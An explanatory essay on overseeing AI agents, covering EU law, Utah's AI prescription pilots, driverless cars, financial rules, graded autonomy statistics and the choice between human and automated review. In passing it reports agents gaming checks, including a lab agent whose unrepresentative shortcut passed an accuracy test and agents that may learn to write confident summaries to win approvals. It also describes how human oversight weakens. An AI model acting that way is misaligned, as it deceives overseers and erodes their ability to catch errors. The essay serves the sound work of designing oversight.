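Under the 2018 guidelines of the EU's data protection authorities, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. This is meant to stop organisations from avoiding the rule on automated decisions through token approval. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an agent's shortlist of job applicants could be the decision even if a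 manager signs the rejection letters.

Articles 14 and 22 protect against different failures. A developer could satisfy Article 14 with good alarms, a clear display and a way to stop the system, without anyone looking at a particular applicant's file. Such oversight might reveal that the agent rejects too many older applicants, but it would not give any of them a hearing. Under Article 22, a company could carefully reconsider every contested rejection and never notice the pattern, since most rejected applicants don't complain. An organisation that wants to avoid both failures needs general oversight of the agent as well as individual review of contested cases.

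### Why agents are hard to fit into these rules

Both laws predate the widespread use of agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act rests on unstated assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each company in the supply chain has a clear role. They illustrate the problem with an agent that Anthropic set up to run an office vending machine. A later version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. The stakes were trivial both times, but the system's performance in the first workplace was a poor guide to its performance in the second.

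A general office agent also has no single intended use. If the practice bought one for its mail and then used it to shortlist receptionists, Article 25 of the AI Act would treat the practice as the provider of a high-risk system. The practice would then have to document and manage the risks of software it did not build and can't inspect. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, explain that this is unrealistic because developers know their models' weaknesses but not where customers will use them, while users know the setting but may not know the weaknesses.

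Agents can also change after release, because they accumulate memory and adapt to what they encounter. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if nobody can trace how its behaviour drifts. Stopping an agent safely is harder than stopping a program that only gives advice. For example, halting an agent after it has cancelled forty appointments but before it has rebooked them does more harm than letting it finish.

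The main difficulty in applying Article 22 is identifying the decision. An agent that handles job applications might search for candidates, open their files, rank them, offer interview slots and send reminders. Suppose it can't open one applicant's CV, leaves the file for later and fills every slot in the meantime. The applicant has lost the chance of a job, but the agent never decided to reject anyone, and the action log may show only a failed attempt to open a file. A human reviewer would have to reconstruct a chain of small steps, most of which look harmless.

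Nannini and colleagues recommend that developers begin by listing all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. On their account, an agent's legal position depends on its field, the actions it takes and whose rights they affect, not on its internal design. A complete list is feasible for an agent with ten fixed tools, but much less so for one that can browse the web or, as Reed and colleagues point out, recruit other agents.

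### Medicine: doctors check the first cases

Utah has gone further than most places in letting AI do work that normally requires a medical licence. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements, and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene.

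The first pilot uses software from Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. Its terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The system verifies the patient's identity, reads a photo of the old label or pill bottle, and checks a national prescription database for anything more recent. It then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health, and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to a doctor at Doctronic.

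Utah uses a similar design, in which doctors' involvement decreases in three stages, for a newer pilot by Nolla Health. The company began offering prescriptions in October 2026, using software that diagnoses acne and prescribes creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) gives the pilot's numbers.

| Pilot | Doctors check before the pharmacy receives it | Doctors check every case afterwards | Doctors check a sample |
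|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic (renewals) | First 250 prescriptions in each medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month |
| Nolla (new acne prescriptions) | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10% a month |

Doctronic's system could originally leave the first stage, in which renewals are checked in advance, after 250 patients in total. The company's list has 191 drugs, so this could have meant little more than one patient per drug. In principle, 250 renewals of hay fever tablets could have ended advance checks on apixaban, a blood thinner. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that each medication group now has to reach 250 prescriptions separately, and that the office must also approve the move to the next stage. The state also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list. Even so, by the rule of thumb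 for error-free trials, 250 renewals without an error would be compatible with an error rate as high as 1.2%.

The early results are encouraging but limited. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 of every 100 requests, and the reviewing doctors agreed with about 65 of these. In the other six or seven, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to the trade publication TechTarget. A second doctor reviewed those cases, and in about two of them neither doctor considered the renewal appropriate. The system escalated the remaining 28 requests, and doctors thought it had been overly cautious in about nine of them.

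The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They also judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered, so they might not have noticed if it had failed to ask about a symptom. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical licensing board, doctors agreed with the system as often as they agreed with one another. This counts in the system's favour, but it also means that a single doctor's disagreement is a poor measure of error, even in a field with trained professionals to judge errors. The state has started an independent evaluation.

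The licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension in April 2026, having learned of it only after it began. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) declined, pointing out that a doctor still reviewed every renewal. Doctors were still doing so seven months into the agreement. The initial term ran until October 2026, and any extension requires a new state decision. At about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits.

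The early results alone can't justify a change as large as the later stages. Doctors who review a 90-day renewal after a month can still stop the last two months of tablets, but they can't undo a bleed that a bad combination of drugs caused in the first week. In the third stage, doctors would never look at most renewals, so they could discover that the system often overlooks kidney disease, for example, but would miss most of the patients it had harmed.

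Utah also relies on severity within the field. Nolla's software diagnoses patients and starts new treatments, which is more demanding than renewing old ones, but it needs only 100 patients to leave the first stage. The main reason is presumably that the eight medicines it can prescribe go on the skin and mostly risk redness or peeling. The state's general policy is to be less willing to test a use the greater and less reversible the harm from a wrong answer could be. The field supplies the doctors, pharmacists and licensing board, but the possible harm still affects how much time they spend on a case.

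### Driverless cars: testing and fleet monitoring

If a remote supervisor needed five seconds to look at the scene and approve a manoeuvre, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 70 metres in that time. Approving each manoeuvre is therefore impossible at that speed, even though an error can kill someone and so seems to warrant the strictest review available.

Operators use remote assistance instead. The car drives itself and contacts a person when it encounters something it can't interpret, such as roadworks that block its lane. At Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the US, that person answers the car's query or suggests a path, while the car keeps control of the steering and brakes. This helps when a car gets stuck but does little about errors the car doesn't detect, because the car initiates the request for help.

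Safety therefore depends mainly on work done before and after the journey. Reed and colleagues observe that regulation of such systems tends to focus on testing and certification before use. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, for example, provides for certifying vehicles and their operators and for what is effectively a driving test for the vehicles. Under the Act's standard, the vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

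Testing alone can't show whether self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers, because fatal crashes are rare. Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for each death on the road. Under the rule of thumb applied to Utah's renewals, a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars were at least that safe. Operators and regulators therefore have to keep monitoring the fleet after approval, using more common events such as injuries and minor collisions. When they find a problem, the operator can correct the software in every car at once.

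In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay still after such a collision. No supervisor could have approved the braking in time, but once the car had stopped, someone could have checked the cameras before it moved again. A rule that treated all driving as too fast for human approval would overlook decisions like this one, where there was time for a check.

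Remote assistance can also fail when many cars need it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars could cross the dark junctions by themselves but sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm. Waymo said that these requests had created a backlog and that slow responses had contributed to congestion. A team large enough for an ordinary day may be far too small when one event triggers requests from across the fleet.

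### Finance: responsible managers and preset limits

Financial regulators have long supervised firms whose transactions they could not examine one by one. They mostly require a firm to know its risks, set limits and make someone answerable for the result.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, took this approach in the AI risk guidelines it proposed in November 2025. They apply to all financial institutions and cover AI agents. An institution would keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate each by its impact, its complexity and how much the institution relies on it. The ratings would determine how strict human oversight, testing, monitoring and other controls had to be. The board and senior management would be responsible for the whole arrangement.

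Any hospital could use the same three criteria. Impact is close to severity, reliance covers how far people have handed over the work, and complexity affects whether anyone can understand what went wrong. The guidelines are specific to finance mainly in who has to follow them and who enforces them. That difference matters in practice because a bank already has risk managers, auditors and a regulator that can demand its records, while a small marketing firm with the same agent may have none of them.

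The UK's rules make particular senior managers accountable for their part of a firm. Reed and colleagues argue that agents weaken the basis for this, because such rules assume that the responsible people can foresee and control risks. They cite the Mills Review, a 2026 report for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which warns that it may become hard to identify who is responsible for an AI's decision. The review also questions whether people can always exercise "meaningful human control". Making a manager responsible may encourage the firm to supervise its agents properly, but the manager still needs to know how to do it.

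"Finance" also includes very different kinds of work, such as trading and lending, and a bank that used one form of oversight for both would supervise at least one of them badly. Trading software can place thousands of orders before anyone reacts, so the EU requires trading firms to block orders that exceed preset limits and to be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. Overseeing this software is more like supervising driverless cars than reviewing loans. A loan decision can wait until the next day, and the applicant may have a right to have a person make it.

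### Agents that cross fields

Suppose a patient who is moving away asks the practice for a refund for a cancelled vaccination, three months of her tablets and a letter to support her claim for disability benefit. The agent handles these requests as one task, although the refund is a financial matter, the tablets are a medical one and the letter will influence a decision about public benefits.

The practice would do better to attach its rules to each action, so that the office manager checks refunds and a doctor checks prescriptions, whatever task they belong to. If it applied the strictest rule to everything, a doctor would spend time checking refunds. For this reason, the inventory that Nannini and colleagues recommend covers the agent's actions as well as its official purpose. By their account, a customer service agent becomes high-risk if a company integrates it into decisions about credit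 or insurance.

Dividing the work by action has its own weakness, because each reviewer checks only part of the case. The agent might copy a detail from the patient's psychiatric history into the refund request to her insurer. The office manager sees the right amount and the doctor sees the right tablets, so both approve, and neither is looking for a breach of confidentiality. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the AI Act inadequate here because agents routinely move between settings, and information that is appropriate in one can be harmful in another. To prevent such a breach, someone at the practice would have to review the whole case, or a technical limit would have to stop the agent from using clinical notes when it writes to an insurer.

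### Harmless tasks in high-risk fields

A field-based rule can also require too much oversight. An agent that removes duplicate applications from a recruitment database works in a high-risk area but has little influence on who gets the job. The AI Act therefore exempts a system in an Annex III area if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. The exemption never covers systems that profile people by using personal data to evaluate their characteristics or behaviour.

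The risk of a task such as renewing a prescription is easy to misjudge. Doctronic's proposal presents renewals as routine administrative work and a lower-risk encounter with a patient. The American College of Physicians objected in a letter to Utah's licensing board that renewals are often more complex than they appear. A doctor may need to consider new symptoms, laboratory results, other illnesses and whether the patient has been taking the drug. A request for more tablets can also be the first sign that a condition is getting worse. An agent that treats the request as clerical could renew the right drug at the right dose and still miss the reason the patient needs to see a doctor.

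The practice's mail has the same problem on a smaller scale. The Act's explanatory recitals list classifying incoming documents as an example of a narrow procedural task, but a letter to the practice may contain an urgent test result. The alarm for unopened hospital letters deals with that danger without anyone having to review the sorting.

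## The case for relaxing oversight as an agent proves reliable

When the medical practice installs its agent, the partners can work out how serious an error might be and who has to check for it, but they can only guess how often the agent will get a dose wrong until it has done some of the work. Patients get hurt if the guess is too low, while a guess that is too high means a doctor spends years confirming changes that were nearly all correct.

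Supervisors can start by overseeing every task closely, then loosen oversight one task at a time as the agent's record allows. The early reviews stop errors and measure how common they are. Supervisors learn the agent's typical mistakes before they have to spot them in a weekly summary, and they gradually shift their time to the tasks that still need it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* supports this approach and calls for developers to use performance data to decide when people can approve fewer actions, instead of fixing the level of autonomy in advance.

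### Graded supervision of trainee doctors

Hospitals have long trained doctors this way. Training schemes divide the work into "entrustable professional activities". *Integration of Entrustable Professional Activities with the Milestones for Emergency Medicine Residents* defines these as units of practice that a supervisor can fully hand over once a trainee has shown they are competent to do them alone. *Defining activities in neurovascular microsurgery training* lists the five levels that most schemes use. The right-hand column adds a rough equivalent for the practice's payments.

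| Level | Trainee doctor | Agent that pays suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Observes only | Reads old invoices and pays nothing |
| 2 | Acts under direct supervision | Prepares payments that the manager checks and releases |
| 3 | Acts with a supervisor quickly available | Pays, but asks the manager about doubtful invoices |
| 4 | Acts with supervision at a distance or afterwards | Pays, and the manager checks a sample each week |
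| 5 | Supervises junior colleagues | Checks the payments of other agents |

*Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)* describes a scheme for radiation technologists in Taiwan that relaxes indirect supervision in three stages. Supervisors first check every item, then only key items, and finally key items only when needed. Utah's prescription pilots similarly reduce doctors' checks in stages.

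Each supervision level applies to a particular activity, so a trainee may take blood alone and still need a senior doctor in the room for a lumbar puncture. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* argues for treating AI the same way, because a chatbot that is useful for practising low-stakes patient interviews may be unsafe as the only source of feedback on a student's communication. *Developing an entrustable professional activity for providing health education and consultation* describes an occupational therapy scheme that also records the risks of failure and an expiry date for each activity. An expiry date would suit agents even better than trainees, because a supplier can replace an agent's underlying model overnight.

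Supervisors don't always judge trainees accurately, though. In *Relationship of Preceptor Ad-hoc Entrustment Decisions to Students' Clinical Skills Performance*, most students whom supervisors trusted to work alone had skill ratings at or near "advanced". The match was less clear at the middle levels of trust, where 41% of students whose written notes still needed a complete double-check had writing skills at or near "advanced". *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* adds that supervisors often make these decisions implicitly and under pressure from service needs. A practice with forty dose changes waiting would feel the same pressure to relax oversight of its agent.

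A supervisor also needs a longer record from an agent than from a trainee before relaxing oversight, because each success is weaker evidence about the next case. A trainee has passed exams, and people who can do the ordinary cases usually notice when a case isn't ordinary, so a supervisor who has watched fifty good procedures can infer a lot about the next one. An agent may handle fifty dose changes perfectly and then make a mistake that no medical student would make.

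### What should count towards promotion

Recent proposals turn graded supervision into rules for agents. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) assigns trust separately for each skill, so a sales agent might assess potential customers on its own but only shadow the contract negotiation on the same call. Legal commitments, hiring decisions and large refunds require human approval however good the agent's record is. A program can lower the agent's trust level after a serious decline, but only a person can raise it. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, also includes automatic demotion, for example when a model upgrade makes the results worse. It makes sense for promotion to be harder than demotion because an unnecessary promotion can hurt someone, whereas an unnecessary review wastes a few minutes.

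*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) gives more exact conditions for promotion. The correction rate, which is the share of outputs in a batch that a person had to correct, must be below a fixed ceiling and lower than it was three batches earlier. If the organisation has a reliable way to score quality, enough outputs must also pass. A person must then authorise the change. Taken literally, these conditions mean that an agent that never needed a correction could never be promoted, because its rate can't fall below zero.

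Weber and Taneja, who work for the company Pheo, ran a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per condition. An AI model scored the quality of the text, so the pilot doesn't show whether the promotion rule makes delegation safe.

A low correction rate can also mean that the reviewer has stopped looking. Weber and Taneja therefore recommend seeded checks, in which someone plants known errors to see whether the reviewer finds them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives another reason for caution. If a reviewer has to correct the date range of every database query before approving it, the approval rate is 100% even though the agent would get every query wrong on its own. The practice should therefore count only payments that the manager approved without changes, and record an error if a supplier disputes one of them three weeks later.

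### How users loosen oversight in practice

Users of Anthropic's Claude Code already give it more freedom as they gain experience, without a formal rule for when to do so. The agent asks for approval before each action by default, but users can switch to automatic approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions choose full auto-approval about 20% of the time, and this rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

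Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, and it suggests that people who approve fewer actions have not simply stopped paying attention. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks, as judged by Claude itself, doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

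However, the figures measure what users did, not how many errors they caught. Some interruptions had nothing to do with errors. In 32% the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to continue alone. A new user who dislikes an action can refuse it at the approval prompt, while someone on auto-approval has to interrupt, so part of the increase in interruptions may be the same objections made in a different way. Experienced users let about 91% of turns run without interruption, and nobody knows how many of those contained a mistake.

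The experienced users may also have been more trusting from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions when Anthropic published the results in February had averaged about five a day. People who distrust an agent are unlikely to use it that much. Coding is also unusually easy to supervise because a developer can run the program and see whether it works. Anthropic expects the shift to be slower, or to look different, in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. These figures therefore don't show that a doctor could safely stop approving dose changes after 750 of them.

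### How long a clean record needs to be

The 3/n rule of thumb for error-free trials shows how much evidence the practice needs, and a little algebra shows where the rule comes from. Suppose the agent has completed n actions without an error, and that each action had the same chance p of being wrong, independently of the others. The probability of such a clean record is (1−p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

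(1−p)^n = 0.05.

For small p, the logarithm of 1−p is close to −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Without review, p·L may not exceed the partners' tolerance T of £50. Replacing p with 3/n gives the length of the record:

n ≥ 3L/T.

| Task | Loss if wrong | Highest acceptable error rate | Clean runs needed | Time needed at 250 working days a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | £20,000 | 0.25% | 1,200 | Almost 5 years |
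| Medication | £500,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 30 years |

An agent with the 0.5% error rate in the original example would make about six wrong payments in 1,200, so it would rightly fail. But a good agent could also fail, because even one that gets only 0.025% of payments wrong, a tenth of the acceptable rate, has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 1,200. After one error, the practice would need about 1,900 payments in total to show that the agent meets the acceptable rate.

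These numbers also depend on somebody noticing every error. If reviewers catch only 80% of errors and the rest are never discovered, the practice needs 1,500 payments or 37,500 dose changes without a detected error. If reviewers approve everything without looking, a clean record of any length is no evidence that the agent is reliable.

The practice can start relaxing oversight before it has the full record. After 600 payments that all prove correct, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.5% and the expected loss is at most £100 per payment. A manager who catches 80% of errors could then keep the remaining loss within £50 by reviewing a random 63% of payments. After 900, reviewing just under a third would be enough.

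The practice may have good reason to keep reviewing payments even after the agent meets the tolerance. A £10 review that catches 80% of wrong payments is worth its cost as long as the error rate is above 0.0625%, and the practice would need 4,800 clean payments to show that the rate is lower.

Defenders of earned autonomy can reply that practices can pool their evidence. A thousand practices with the same agent would make 30,000 dose changes in eight working days. This is the best answer to the 30-year figure, but it works only if the practices use the same version, treat similar patients and report errors in the same way. The dose changes also have to be independent of one another. If the agent relies on a drug database with a wrong entry, every practice may repeat the same mistake on the same day, and 30,000 changes then provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent ones would.

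### Rare errors and model updates

Suppose the agent always gets the dose wrong for patients with a particular combination of kidney disease and medication, and one dose change in 5,000 involves such a patient. Its error rate is 0.02%, twice the acceptable level. Even so, after a year and 1,000 dose changes, there is an 82% chance that no such patient has come up and the agent's record is perfect, and the rarer these patients are, the longer the record is likely to stay that way.

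*READY or Not* proposes that organisations where a few failures cause very large losses also estimate the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. Its own test used 375 cases to confirm each policy, so such an estimate would rest on about four of them, and better statistics can't make up for that shortage. If the estimate is too uncertain, the paper recommends reporting that the evidence is insufficient instead of relaxing the limit.

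The 3/n rule also assumes a constant error rate, which a model update can change. If the supplier replaces the model every six months, the practice never collects more than about 125 payments from one version. The upper bound is then 2.4%, almost ten times the acceptable rate. The new version may well be better, but the practice can't establish that from the old version's payments. *READY or Not* requires the organisation to run the agent again after any material change to the agent, its tools, its environment or the kind of cases it handles. A new task also calls for new evidence, since a thousand correct payments to regular suppliers are little evidence that the agent will handle refunds to patients correctly.

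The practice could recover some of the evidence by testing the new version on old invoices with known answers. This works less well for tasks where the agent's own actions affect what happens next, such as rearranging a week of appointments. Old cases also cannot show whether the agent will behave the same way once it is no longer under review.

### Keeping review for doubtful cases

An agent whose track record falls short of the requirement could still do part of a task alone if its own confidence showed which answers to check. *READY or Not* tests this with 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits. In one type of audit, the agent reads an intensive-care patient's record and decides whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It also states its confidence. Answers with confidence above a threshold are accepted without review, and a person handles the rest.

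Let a be the share of cases that go through without review, q the agent's success rate on those cases, and v the success rate of human review on the others. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = a·q + (1−a)·v.

The paper assumes that v is 0.9. It uses half the cases to find the threshold that needs the least review while exceeding the target by five percentage points, then tests that threshold on the other half. The arrangement qualifies only if the 95% lower bound on its reliability reaches the target, which is 76% in the main comparison.

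GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But GPT-5.4 needed human review in 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly. GLM-5.2 reached an estimated 76.2% with review of 10.9% of cases, but it failed because the lower bound was only 72.5%. An organisation that looked only at the average would have given it too little oversight.

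Weaker reviewers have to check more cases, because each review adds less to overall reliability. GPT-5.4 would need review in 27.2% of cases with perfect reviewers, but in 68.8% with reviewers who succeed 80% of the time. The paper also calculates the lowest reviewer success rate at which each arrangement would still qualify. For Sonnet 5 this is 67.7%, well below the assumed 90%. For GPT-5.6-Luna it is 89%, so reviewers slightly worse than assumed would disqualify it.

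Relaxed oversight is harder to justify because an organisation has to measure its reviewers as well as its agent. The 76% target is also far below the 99.99% that the practice would need for unreviewed dose changes. In this test, no arrangement could exceed the reviewers' assumed success rate of 90%, because the agents were less reliable than that even on the cases where they were most confident.

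### Tightening oversight after an incident

A long record of success can make an organisation slow to react to an error. After 1,199 correct payments, one payment to a fraudster hardly changes the agent's average accuracy. But if the agent has saved the fraudster's account details, its next few payments may be much riskier than usual.

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model this kind of clustering. With only one type of incident, the rate of new incidents at time t in their simulation is

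λ(t) = μ + (1−e)·Σφ(t−t_i),

where μ is the background rate, the t_i are the times of earlier incidents and e is the effort spent on checking, from 0 to 1. The function φ gives the extra risk from each incident, which fades with time. Checking reduces this extra risk but not the background rate. At any point, either a person directs the work with AI assistance or the agent works alone. The supervisor balances the quality of the work against staff costs, instability and the cost of each handover.

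Yan and colleagues trained a program to make these decisions in a simulated project. In an example run, the program became more likely to take control after incidents. During quiet periods, it then checked less and became more likely to hand control back. When the agent started in control, the program scored −93.6 on the combined measure, compared with −98.1 for leaving the agent alone throughout. When a person started in control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for keeping the person there.

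The right amount of human control depended heavily on the assumptions. For projects that started under the agent's control, a person was in charge 46% of the time at baseline. This fell to 0.9% when incidents had half as much effect on later incidents, and rose to 74% when they had one and a half times as much. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75% to 125% of its baseline cut the time a person was in charge from 76% to 14%, and incidents increased. A practice that counted its wage bill but not the harm to patients would therefore return control to the agent too early.

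Some evidence suggests that incidents cluster. In 78 coding sessions set aside for testing, which contained 52 incidents, a model that used the history of earlier incidents predicted new ones better than a model without it. Yan and colleagues found a similar advantage in 950 runs of another benchmark, but they describe both analyses as exploratory. They did not test the effects of human takeover outside the simulation.

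Their model also assumes that the supervisor sees incidents promptly and that clustering makes errors more frequent but not more severe. Prompt detection is realistic for a software crash but not for a wrong dose, which may take weeks to cause symptoms. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that such delays let incidents accumulate before anyone takes over, which can make continuous supervision more valuable. Their program also sets only the probability of a handover at each moment, not its exact timing, so the practice would still need a way to stop the agent immediately in an emergency.

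Taking back control helps only if the person can still do the job. Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, notes that giving a task back to someone doesn't immediately restore the skill they need for it. In an experiment that Heydari cites, students did better while they had an ordinary GPT-4 interface, but once it was taken away they did worse than students who had never used it. A doctor who has not reviewed a dose change for two years may miss errors that were once obvious. The practice should therefore keep its doctors reviewing some dose changes even if the agent eventually proves reliable enough to make them alone.

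## Whether people or automated checks should do the reviewing

If the practice's doctors review only enough dose changes to stay good at it, something else has to catch the errors in the rest. An automated check could examine every change within seconds, at any hour, without lapses in attention. Some researchers still want to keep people closely involved and to design agents around what supervisors need. Some developers want automated checks to do the routine reviewing and people to handle only the exceptions.

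### The case for keeping people closely involved

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that the risks to people grow with the control they hand over to an agent. It defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond predefined constraints. It concludes that nobody should develop one, and favors semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control. That position does not rule out automated checks, since an agent that works within fixed limits could still count as semi-autonomous if a program reviewed most of its actions. The paper also acknowledges that the balance of risks and benefits depends on what the people involved do.

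Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote that paper, has since argued with Ghosh and Passi in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that agents make people worse at this job. In their account, a user wants the task finished but, as supervisor, must also look for reasons to stop the agent. Requests for approval come so often that the user stops reading them closely. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that used to keep the user in practice and aware of what was going on. When something unusual happens, the user is less able to judge it and has lost track of what the agent has done. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because automation leaves people the cases it least prepares them to handle.

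Mitchell and colleagues add that the agent may adapt to weakening supervision. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and may train later versions on it. If the practice's doctors approve dose changes faster when the summary is short and confident, the supplier could end up with an agent that writes such summaries whether or not the doses are right. The doctors would then check even less closely. The paper suggests this loop is possible but does not measure it.

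### How supervisors lose skill

Tiredness, lost skill and lack of training all make people worse at supervising an agent, but they need different remedies. A tired doctor recovers after a break. A doctor who has not set a dose unaided for a year needs practice, and a junior doctor who has always worked with the agent may never have learned how to set one. Mitchell and colleagues treat these problems as parts of one decline, which makes their evidence look more uniform than it is. For example, they cite early evidence that people who write essays with a language model have reduced brain connectivity, but this does not show whether those people would miss an agent's mistakes.

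A study of colonoscopy measured skill more directly. In this procedure, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out possible growths. They compared only examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months afterwards.

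That is a large drop in a short time, and it fits the idea that doctors who get used to the AI's help search less carefully without it. But the study was observational, so differences between the two groups of patients or a heavier workload in the second period could explain part of the drop. The study also measured how well doctors did the task alone and did not test how well they catch an AI's errors, which is a related but different skill.

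Keeping people as reviewers may not prevent this kind of loss, because reviewing is not the same as doing the work. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, gives the example of a lawyer who may lose the feel for what is missing from contracts after two years of reviewing AI drafts. It recommends regular work without the system, much as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. In the medical practice, a doctor could set every tenth dose from scratch. This would help whether a doctor or an automated check reviewed the other nine, so the risk of losing skills is not in itself a reason to have people approve everything.

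### Designing oversight around the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to build tools that make supervisors think, and organisations to protect the time and skills this takes. A doctor could write down a dose before seeing the agent's proposal, so that the proposal doesn't influence the doctor's judgment. The agent could also group related changes so that the doctor reviews a patient's whole treatment at once. The medical practice could limit how long anyone reviews without a break, move people between tasks, and stop judging them by how fast they clear the queue.

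The practice could also watch for signs that review is getting weaker. If doctors spend less time on each change but approve the same share, or stop opening the notes for the riskiest drugs, they may no longer be paying attention. Planting known errors would test their attention more directly, and the practice could offer a break or retraining to a doctor who misses one. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that managers could misuse it to judge performance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing any better.

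These proposals come mostly from research on older kinds of automation and on AI that gives advice, and the paper does not test them on agents. Some also require a lot of work from users. For example, a doctor who works out every dose before looking at the agent's has done most of the work the agent was supposed to save. Mitchell and colleagues report early evidence that users dislike designs that reduce their reliance on AI, so a supplier that adopted such designs could lose customers to competitors.

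They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people a page to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference makes adaptation harder, but not impossible. The colonoscopy result also suggests that some of the adaptation may make people worse at reviewing.

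Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, places more of the responsibility on developers and on the organisations that use agents. Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell, so the two works are not independent. The report's four requirements for oversight are knowledge of the system, observation of what it does, control over it and timely intervention. In the systems they observed, developers mostly provided ways to intervene, because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. Users may then become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures they had no real chance of preventing.

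Their best evidence comes from a computational biology laboratory testing agents. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged the speeds of each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. By chance, that fly's speeds were close to the group's average, so the agent's answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

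A check that compared only the final numbers would have approved the same method for the next batch of flies, even though the chosen fly might not be typical. The case supports having an expert review the agent's procedure. It does not show that the expert has to do so every time, and the laboratory examined the runs after they finished.

### The case for automating routine review

Anthropic's argument for automated review starts from how people use approval prompts. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of requests to take an action but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most of the requests are harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. But many users also avoid the requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that approved some shell commands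 in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Without an automated check, these users' agents would often have acted with no review.

Automated review is also cheap. In tests reported in *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an AI reviewer typically took about three seconds per command and cost about two US cents per task. At that price, automated review could be worthwhile even for the practice's mail, which is too expensive for people to review. With an expected loss of 10p per letter, a 2p check would save money if it caught more than a fifth of the errors, not counting the cost of any letters it held back by mistake.

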